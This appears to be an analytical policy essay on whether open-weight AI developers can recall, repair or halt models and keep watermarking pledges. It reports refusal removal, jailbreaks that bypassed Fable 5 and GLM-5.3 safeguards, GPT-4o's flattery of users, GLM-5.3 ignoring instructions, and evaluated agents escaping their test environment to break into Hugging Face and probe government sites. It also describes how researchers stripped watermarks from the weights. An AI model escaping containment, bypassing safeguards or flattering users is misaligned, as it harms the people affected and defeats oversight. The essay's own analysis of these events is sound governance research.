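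Use restrictions also give a developer grounds to ask a platform such as Hugging Face to remove a derivative. A developer that released its model under the MIT licence can still complain about a dangerous version, but it can't say that the modification or its purpose broke the licence, so the platform would have to act under its own rules. Removal makes a model harder to find, which may deter casual users.

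Google's terms for its Gemma models have had this kind of partial effect. They forbid "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* describes five versions of Gemma-2-27B that its researchers made without refusals. They withheld all five because they weren't sure Google's terms allowed sharing them, and released their altered versions of the other nine models. But they found that other people had already published versions of Gemma-2-27B on Hugging Face with the refusals removed.

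## Rollback, recall and repair

Closing an account stops one customer, but when the fault is in the model itself, the developer has to change or remove the model for everyone. A rollback gives all users an earlier or repaired version, and a recall takes the model away from everyone who has it. A repair fixes a weakness in the weights or in the safeguards around them.

Several of the frameworks that METR compared promise repairs, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's also provided for withdrawing a deployed model. Anthropic has since made a more urgent promise, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. The promise accompanies a severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other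 partners. If the final version requires the same of all of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google won't be able to comply for the models whose weights they have published.

### Withdrawal and recall in European law

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. If a company finds such a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the company to keep the model off the market, restrict it, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". The company then adds safeguards and reassesses the risk before going ahead.

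Measure 4.2 makes no exception for published weights, although the drafters clearly considered them elsewhere. For instance, the duty to protect a model from theft ends once anyone can download its weights. The code also requires each company to report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. An open-weight developer that reports these conditions honestly will be listing situations in which it should recall the model but can't.

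The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *Article 93*, its page on that part of the Act. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available. Before requesting any measure, the EU's AI Office can open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk in other ways, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. An open-weight developer would have good reason to prefer this route, since it could offer measures it can carry out.

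Whether such a developer could obey a recall request depends on what "recall" means. The Act defines the word only for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. In the text published by the European Commission, recalling a system means any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal aims only to stop further supply. If the same definitions apply to models, an open-weight developer can withdraw a model by taking down its download pages and closing its own service. It could arguably recall the model too, by asking everyone to delete their copies, because the definition requires only that a measure aim at one of these results, even if it fails.

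That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of Measure 4.2, which requires steps to "ensure" that the risks are and will remain acceptable. Companies are also asked to interpret the code in light of its purpose. Asking people to delete a file doesn't ensure that the risks remain acceptable if the most dangerous people will ignore the request.

Modified versions of a model make a recall even harder. Tse and colleagues note that, under the EU rules, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A request to the original developer might therefore not cover the most heavily altered versions, and the Commission would have to find the people who made them.

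### Two withdrawals by hosts

OpenAI finished rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025 about five days after the faulty update first reached users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was flattering users, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything.

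Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later suspected that several changes had combined to cause the fault, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

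A rollback has limits even for a host. It couldn't undo any decision that a user had already made on the model's advice.

Anthropic withdrew two models much faster in June 2026, because the US government required it to. It had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before it gave any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence.

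The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that it had done so by the next day.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws, in one case writing code to show how to exploit one. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to "recalling a commercial model" deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In its own tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but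 if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers.

The repair took a little over two weeks. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June, a selected group of American organisations won approval to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

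Anthropic did not mention changing the model's weights in this repair. The new classifier runs on Anthropic's side, so someone with a private copy of Fable 5 could have left it out. Anthropic also keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to study jailbreaks. If the government had sent the same letter to a company that had already published its weights, the company could have closed its service and download pages, but copies abroad would have kept running.

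### Withdrawals after the weights were public

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a language model based on one of Mistral AI's. Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours, Android Authority reported. On 16 April the team apologised on X, explaining that it hadn't released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, which covers output such as insults, threats and sexual content. Microsoft's policies required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot. An open-weight developer can fully carry out this kind of pre-release check, but a single oversight was enough to make Microsoft's fail.

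Several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded it again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment. The deletion also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, which was hosting it for customers, described a surge of interest from Reddit users who wanted it because they assumed it was toxic.

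OctoAI left the model on its service and had the testing company Vijil check it for toxicity. Across 9,900 prompts, WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, compared with 89.46 for the Mistral model it was built on, where higher scores mean less toxic output. It did slightly worse on 50 adversarial prompts, passing 96% while the Mistral model passed all of them. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but the accident probably did little harm. Microsoft could not have known that when it pulled the model, and a dangerous model would have been just as easy to copy.

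WizardLM-2 was still circulating more than two years later. Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, the page for one re-uploaded copy, showed 9,808 downloads in the preceding month when it was archived in July 2026. The hosting company Featherless was still offering the model that May. Its page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024), gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which grants irrevocable permission to copy. If Microsoft did release the model on those terms, it probably had no legal claim against the people who kept copies either.

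Other withdrawals have had similar results. In August 2024 the AI company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from its Hugging Face page, but other people's copies remained available on the site. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled the public code repository for VibeVoice, a speech generator, after finding that people had used it in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose. Copies of VibeVoice also stayed online, and the people who had misused it already had the files.

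### Why a repaired version doesn't replace the old one

After an open-weight developer publishes a repaired model, everyone who has the old one has to hear about the repair, download the new version, check that their software still works with it and switch over. Tse and colleagues write that updates to open-weight models work only if downstream developers voluntarily adopt them.

Anyone who has modified the model has more work to do. Someone who fine-tuned the faulty version usually has to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired one, and someone who compressed it has to compress the new weights. In March 2025, the Hugging Face page for one compressed copy, *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*, listed 19 compressed versions of WizardLM-2, and the maker of each would have had to replace it. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few popular models, one uncorrected flaw can make those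 applications fail in related ways.

Honest users may also have good reasons to wait. A hospital that has spent months checking one version of a model won't want to replace it overnight with another that may answer differently. A repair can make a model less useful, much as Anthropic's new classifier made Fable 5 block more harmless requests. Fable's users had to accept this to keep using the model, but someone running their own copy of a model can keep the old version if they think it is better.

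A person who wants to misuse the model has no reason to install the repair. Announcing it may even help them, because it shows that the old version has a weakness and perhaps where to look. Anthropic's proposed severity scale partly measures how soon a jailbreak could cause real harm, based on how easily people can find it and turn it into an attack. A host that repairs the weakness quickly can make the jailbreak useless before it spreads, but it will still work on any old downloaded copy that someone keeps.

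Outsiders don't know exactly how fast users of open models move to new versions. WizardLM-2's download count indicates how long a withdrawn model can stay in circulation, but it doesn't measure how quickly people would adopt a repaired one. After a repair, a developer could compare monthly downloads of the old and new versions and count the new derivatives people build on each. But someone still running a file they downloaded last year adds nothing to either count, so the comparison would probably overstate the share of users who had switched.

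### What the developer can still do

How well the remaining remedies work depends mainly on who the fault harms. Most users will want a repair once they know that a model gives them bad advice or leaves their software open to attack. But those who want to use the model to harm other people will avoid a repair that would stop them.

A developer can ask the major platforms to remove the model. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model whose risk is unacceptable, and they accept that if the risk becomes clear only after release, the wider ecosystem has to respond. Platforms are among the few places where anyone can still act. But removal achieves little unless the platform also looks for re-uploads. After Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 from its own pages on Hugging Face, copies stayed on the same site. A platform can recognise exact copies automatically by comparing files,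 but compressed and fine-tuned versions are different files and take more effort to find.

The developer can also notify the companies it knows are running the model. This could reach many people quickly, because a host can stop offering a model to all its customers at once. But OctoAI kept hosting WizardLM-2 even though it knew Microsoft had withdrawn it. A notice is more likely to work if the host has already agreed to obey it. Meta's agreements with large hosts of Muse Spark Open, for example, could include a duty to remove or replace a faulty version. A developer that releases its model under the MIT or Apache licence has no such agreement to rely on.

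Releasing a better successor may persuade more users to stop using a flawed model than a warning would. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 under a generic name because it planned to keep changing the model behind it to whichever variant was best. Customers of a service like that would move to an improved version without doing anything, as they would with a closed model. People who run their own copies might also switch if the successor is faster or more capable, so a developer would do well to include a safety repair in a release that people want for other reasons. This works poorly when the problem is a dangerous ability, because the old model would still have it and a more capable successor might have more of it.

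The most useful step a developer can take is to offer a new model only through its own service for a few weeks before publishing the weights. It would then have a fair chance of catching a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which became clear within three days of the first release, while it could still roll the model back. The EU code lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, first having vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widening access through the API, and publishing the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A hosted trial won't show what people can do by retraining the model, though, because they need the weights to retrain it.

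## Pledges to halt deployment

Testing a model on the developer's own servers helps only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights when the test goes badly. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised something like this in paragraph IV, agreeing to "further develop and deploy" their models only if, by their own assessment, the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy" a model at all.

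### Two readings of Seoul IV

Paragraph IV may require only that a company not begin an unsafe deployment. An open-weight developer can honour this as fully as a developer that hosts its own model, but it has only one chance per model, because it cannot reverse the decision after uploading the weights.

The paragraph could also mean that a company must stop a deployment it has already begun if new evidence shows that the risk is too high. The word "further" supports this reading, as does the reference to a model that "poses" excessive risk. Only a company that hosts its model can keep this version of the promise. An open-weight developer that deletes its download page may satisfy the wording, but it doesn't bring the risk back below the threshold.

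The promise not to *develop* a dangerous model is easier to keep, since training takes place on the developer's own computers. But a developer's earlier releases can weaken even this promise. According to Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on real software flaws, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so if Z.ai had cancelled GLM-5.3, another well-funded team could have tried to make the same improvements. That team would still have needed time to build training exercises as good as Z.ai's.

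### Halt clauses in the frameworks

Some frameworks also cover development. One common element METR lists is a promise to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the company has suitable safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets conditions for both developing and deploying models. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the higher Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

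An open-weight developer could adopt these clauses unchanged because they apply before it publishes the weights. DeepSeek's new policy also applies before publication. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company won't go ahead with a release if the risk is unacceptable.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy went further, since it also provided for withdrawing a model already in use. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the company's commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic can still stop a hosted model, though its promise to do so is now weaker. An open-weight developer that copied the version 2.2 promise could not keep it, because it cannot withdraw weights that others have already downloaded.

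Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since described a looser condition. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November in which Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI couldn't be built safely. Outsiders can't check this condition as they could check a test score against a published threshold. Amodei also proposed that governments block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. For an open-weight model, a government would have to act before the weights are published.

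### The training delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the second half of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

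Eleven days later, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra's test results and an incident involving Hugging Face as the main reasons. In that incident, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Before starting the large run, OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended and that its safeguards worked.

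OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models in training, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI paused training in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 18 November the company described its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which, 刘 reports, confirmed that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards.

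Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in his essay. The company moved pretraining, the main training run, of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the aim was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", as quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment. It also postponed some product launches, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026).

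These delays show that large companies will sometimes give up time for safety, even when no promise compels them to. Anthropic's delay came nine months after it removed its pause commitments. But both companies delayed models that no customer was using yet, and an open-weight developer could do the same. Stopping a popular product would be stronger evidence of their willingness, but only a company that hosts the model can do that.

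### What the power to stop is worth

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how much more cautious an open-weight developer might need to be. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of proving dangerous, in which case misusers cause harm at a steady rate of *h* per month. The developer finds out after 3 months, and the model stays useful to misusers for 36 months.

The expected harm is 3*ph* for a host, which stops the model when it finds the danger, and 36*ph* for an open-weight developer, which can't stop it. To accept no more expected harm than the host, the open-weight developer needs a *p* one-twelfth as large. If the host would release a model with a 6% chance of proving dangerous, the open-weight developer should wait until the chance is 0.5%.

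The factor of twelve is the model's useful life divided by the time the host takes to find the danger. If the host took a year, the factor would fall to three, and if it never found the danger, the two releases would be equally harmful. Being able to halt deployment therefore prevents little harm if the host monitors badly, or if most of the harm comes from a single catastrophic attack in the first month.

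Three other assumptions need relaxing. The first is that misusers have no other way to get an equivalent model, because they may soon have one anyway. In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattack skills. Suppose a developer publishes a model as capable as the best closed ones, and a competitor publishes an equally dangerous one six months later. Misusers would have had the same help from the seventh month on without the first release, so that release adds six months of harm, or 6*ph*, which is only twice the host's figure. If an equivalent open-weight model is already available, neither kind of release adds any harm.

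This is marginal-risk reasoning, so it carries the usual danger that each developer will excuse its own release by predicting a competitor's.

Developers can also lose control of hosted models. If there is a 10% chance that thieves take the weights at release and spread them, the host's expected harm is 0.9 × 3*ph* plus 0.1 × 36*ph*, or 6.3*ph*. The open-weight developer's expected harm is then 5.7 times the host's, rather than 12 times. Anthropic's work to secure its weights should lower the chance of theft, so it also protects the company's ability to halt deployment.

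Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after guardrails kept American frontier models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If defenders with open copies prevented half of the harm, the open-weight figure would fall to 18*ph*. To match the host's 3*ph*, they would have to prevent about 92% of the harm.

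| Assumption | Hosted | Open-weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3*ph* | 36*ph* | 12 |
| An equivalent open-weight model appears after 6 months | 3*ph* | 6*ph* | 2 |
| 10% chance that thieves spread the hosted weights | 6.3*ph* | 36*ph* | 5.7 |
| Defenders with open copies prevent half the harm | 3*ph* | 18*ph* | 6 |
| All three changes | 3.3*ph* | 3*ph* | 0.9 |

With all three changes, the open-weight release does slightly less harm than the hosted one. But this result unfairly leaves out the help that hosted models give defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic hosts and made available only to a limited group. The comparison should count an open release's help to defenders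 only when they couldn't have got it from a host.

A developer can thus justify almost any ratio by choosing its assumptions. If it relies on competitors or defenders to make its release acceptable, it should publish its estimates for both so that others can challenge them.

### Staged release and GLM-5.3

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer halt the model's deployment, but it can delay publishing them. Tse and colleagues recommend considering several kinds of limited access before full publication, including access for vetted researchers and auditors, and downloads for approved users only. They argue that developers often have to decide which kind of access suits a model, not simply whether to release it.

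Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is a good test of the approach. The company announced the model on 14 August and said it would delay releasing the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners tested it in controlled environments. Z.ai limited the most sensitive cyber functions to these partners and to verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Before the weights came out, other customers could use the model through Z.ai's subscriptions and API.

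IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation. The licence allows people to run and fine-tune the model and sell products based on it. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service.

| Stage | Who had access | What Z.ai could still stop |
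|---|---|---|
| Before 14 August | Z.ai | Training, testing and the whole release |
| Partner testing | Selected partners in controlled environments | The partners' access and all later stages |
| Hosted access, before 28 August | Partners, verified users and ordinary customers, with different limits | Any account, any function, the whole service and publication of the weights |
| From 28 August | Anyone who downloaded the weights | Its own service, its own download page and future models |

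When Z.ai launched the model, it acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used it once the weights were public. On 6 September, nine days after publication, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in the preceding month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

Important outside evidence came only after that. On 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment rating GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques didn't succeed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in such a result, though the researchers also accepted that GLM-5.3 could help defenders.

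A month later, the AI security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Z.ai had already published test scores for the model's cyber skills, so these reports might not have changed its decision. The findings on safeguards and ignored instructions could have given it a reason to wait, but they came too late.

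The delay also did less to prevent misuse of downloaded copies than of hosted ones. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai had described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the refusal training was included in the released weights.

Even so, the delay was a step forward. A governance researcher at Concordia AI, which works with Z.ai, said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for holding back weights. OpenAI and Anthropic go further with their models most capable of exploiting flaws, requiring organisations to stay registered for as long as they use them.

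OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of an attacker's choosing. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. But Kimi K3 is a weak guide to GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% to Kimi's 32.2% in Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests.

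The main weakness of the GLM-5.3 stages was that they were too short. In the illustrative calculation, the danger takes three months to appear, so a two-week trial would prevent none of the harm from published weights. A trial of a little over three months would let the developer cancel publication and limit the expected harm to about 3*ph*, the same as for a permanently hosted model. For GLM-5.3, the American assessment came 34 days after launch and Irregular's report came 76 days after. Z.ai would have had to wait about eleven weeks to see both, and the testers might have taken longer without the weights.

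A longer trial wouldn't catch everything either, because attackers who know the model's weights will be released can wait to download them. During the trial, the developer could also give outside testers the weights under contract so they can try retraining the model, though the weights might leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

Z.ai gave its two-week estimate at launch, before the extra evaluations were complete. A date helps customers plan, but it also pressures the developer to publish on time. A developer could come closer to the promise in Seoul IV by saying in advance which tests have to finish before it publishes the weights, and which results would make it withhold them.

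## Watermarking pledges and open image and audio generators

White House commitment 5, on marking AI-generated content, applies each time someone makes a picture or a recording. After an open-weight release, that often happens on a computer the developer cannot access, so a longer trial before release would do little to help the developer keep the commitment.

### What companies promised to mark

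In the White House text, companies agree to develop "robust mechanisms" that let people tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. They can use provenance data (a record of where a file came from), a watermark (a hidden signal that a detector can read) or both. Whichever they use must identify the service or model that made the content. Companies also promise tools or programming interfaces for checking whether their system made a particular piece of content.

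The commitment excludes content that people can easily tell from reality, presumably including most cartoons. It also excludes content designed to be recognisable as generated by the company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice. It covers only systems introduced after the company has developed its watermarking system, and it sets no deadline for developing one. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that the commitment doesn't set a precise standard for watermarks.

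Stability AI has the most trouble with this promise because it built its business on downloadable generators, including Stable Diffusion for images and Stable Audio Open for sound. Among the other signatories, Meta has published weights for the sound generator AudioGen, Microsoft for the speech generator VibeVoice, and Nvidia for its Cosmos video models. Google, OpenAI and Adobe host their best-known image generators. Black Forest Labs, which makes the popular FLUX image models, never signed.

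Stability AI also signed a narrower promise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. Twenty companies, including Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, agreed to take steps against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord covered convincing fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about when, where and how to vote. The companies promised to work toward attaching machine-readable information, "as appropriate", to realistic audio, video and images that people make with their models. They acknowledged that every method of identifying such content has limitations.

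An open-weight developer can keep the Munich promise, since the developer only has to work toward marking and can decide where marking is appropriate. Signatories that run social media platforms also agreed to look for deceptive election content on those platforms, which they can do no matter who made the generator.

### Three ways to mark a picture

Metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the pixels, such as the name of the program that made the picture. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that people can easily change or delete it, and that social media platforms often strip it automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for signing metadata cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody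 has altered the metadata, but it doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. Metadata is therefore fragile even when a hosted service adds it, and people who run the generator themselves can leave it out.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the pixels. Many developers add it with a separate program after the generator has finished. A host runs that program on its own servers, but in an open release it is part of the code that comes with the weights. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing one line of the source code could turn off the watermark in the original Stable Diffusion release. The watermark was also weak even when left on. In tests of the same technique, the detector read 86% of the hidden bits correctly from unedited images, but only 52% after heavy cropping, when guessing would get 50%.

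Some methods hide the mark in the random noise from which an image generator starts. In *WaveMark*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) recovered every bit of such a mark from unedited images. But software sets the noise, and *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who controls the software can avoid this kind of mark too.

The remaining option is to train the watermark into the weights, so that every picture the generator makes carries it unless someone changes the model.

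| Method | What makes the mark | Hosted service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The program that saves the file | The host adds it, but users and platforms can strip it | The user can leave it out |
| Watermark from separate code | A program that runs before or after the generator | The host can add it to every picture | The user can skip that program |
| Watermark in the weights | The generator itself | Every picture gets it | Every picture gets it until someone alters the weights |

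### How Stable Signature works

Researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria developed Stable Signature, the best-known watermark of this last kind. It works with image generators that first produce a picture in compressed form and then use a component called a decoder to turn it into pixels. Stable Signature changes only the decoder.

Fernandez and colleagues first train two neural networks together. One hides a string of ones and zeros in ordinary images, and the other, called the extractor, reads it back. The training software crops, compresses or otherwise edits the images before the extractor reads them, so the extractor learns to recover the string from altered images. The team then keeps only the extractor.

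The next step is to choose a fixed 48-bit signature and fine-tune the decoder to produce images from which the extractor can read it. The training also aims to keep the images close to what the original decoder would have produced. Fine-tuning takes fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned decoder hides the signal mainly in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice it.

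To test an image, the detector counts how many of the 48 extracted bits match the signature. In an unmarked image, each bit has a 50% chance of matching, like a coin toss. The probability of at least *t* matches is therefore

P(M ≥ *t*) = [C(48, *t*) + C(48, *t* + 1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

where M is the number of matches and C(48, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* bits out of 48. The developer decides how many false alarms it can accept and sets *t* accordingly. If it requires 41 matches, about three unmarked images in ten million will set off a false alarm. If it requires 44, fewer than one in a billion will.

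At a false-alarm rate of one in a billion unmarked images, Fernandez and colleagues detected the watermark in 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their original size, and 65% of images after a combination of cropping, a brightness change and compression. They measured these detection rates on 1,000 images for each of ten signatures, but calculated the false-alarm rate from a formula because a one-in-a-billion event is too rare to measure directly.

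The method can also give each user a copy of the model with a different signature. The team estimated that the method could identify the right user among 100,000 from 98% of unedited images and 40% of images with the combined edits. This could help a developer that sends weights to approved testers find out whose copy leaked. Individual signatures don't work for a public release, where everyone downloads the same file, but commitment 5 only requires the mark to identify the model or service.

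### What it costs to remove the mark

Fernandez and colleagues also tried to remove the watermark from the model itself. They found this difficult without visibly damaging the pictures, which suggested that Stable Signature might suit open releases.

Hu and colleagues overturned that result about a year later. They altered a watermarked copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 so that more than 94% of its images escaped detection, with little visible loss of quality. Their detector allowed up to one false alarm in 10,000, which made it more sensitive than the one-in-a-billion detector and harder to evade.

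Removing the watermark took about 14 minutes on one graphics card. Hu and colleagues also considered a developer that withholds the encoder, which compresses existing pictures and isn't needed to generate new ones. Removal then took about six days on one card, or about a day and a half on four. Withholding the encoder makes the attack take about 600 times as long on one card, but only one person has to carry it out before sharing the altered model with everyone else.

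People can also remove watermarks from finished images that hosted services produce. Cao and colleagues report that the best attacks can suppress the watermark with little visible damage. But an attacker has to process each image separately. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the attack on individual images that did the least visible damage took about 11 minutes per image and required access to the watermark extractor.

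This makes it harder to keep the other half of commitment 5, the promise of a detection tool. Fernandez and colleagues advise keeping the extractor private, because someone who has it can erase a watermark with less damage or add one to a genuine photograph. A developer can publish the generator but offer the detector only as an online service that limits how often each person can use it. This reduces the danger, but attackers can still learn something from the service's answers.

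### Audio and text

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, Meta's speech watermark. AudioSeal uses one network trained to add a faint signal to a finished recording and another trained to find it. The detector gives a separate result for each sixteen-thousandth of a second, so it can find a single altered word in a genuine speech.

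The team tested AudioSeal on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips, first unedited and then with 14 kinds of editing. On average, it detected 98% of the marked clips and wrongly flagged 4% of the unmarked ones. It made no mistakes on clips compressed as MP3s. But it flagged 60% of the unmarked clips after a filter removed their low frequencies, so it is useless for clips edited that way. The averages also somewhat overstate AudioSeal's accuracy, because the team chose the best detection threshold for each kind of edit. A platform couldn't do this because it wouldn't know how someone had edited a clip.

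San Roman and colleagues detected 99% of watermarked audio clips played 25% faster, but *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that ordinary edits, especially speed changes, substantially reduced detection. *SoK* (2025), a review of 22 audio watermarking schemes, found that none survived every kind of distortion it tested.

AudioSeal is a separate program, so people who run a speech generator on their own computers can leave it out. *P2Mark* (2025) describes a watermark for open speech generators that is merged into the weights, with sound quality and accuracy comparable to existing methods. Users can't remove it simply by changing the code, which is an improvement. But Stable Signature had the same advantage, and Hu and colleagues removed its watermark by changing the weights.

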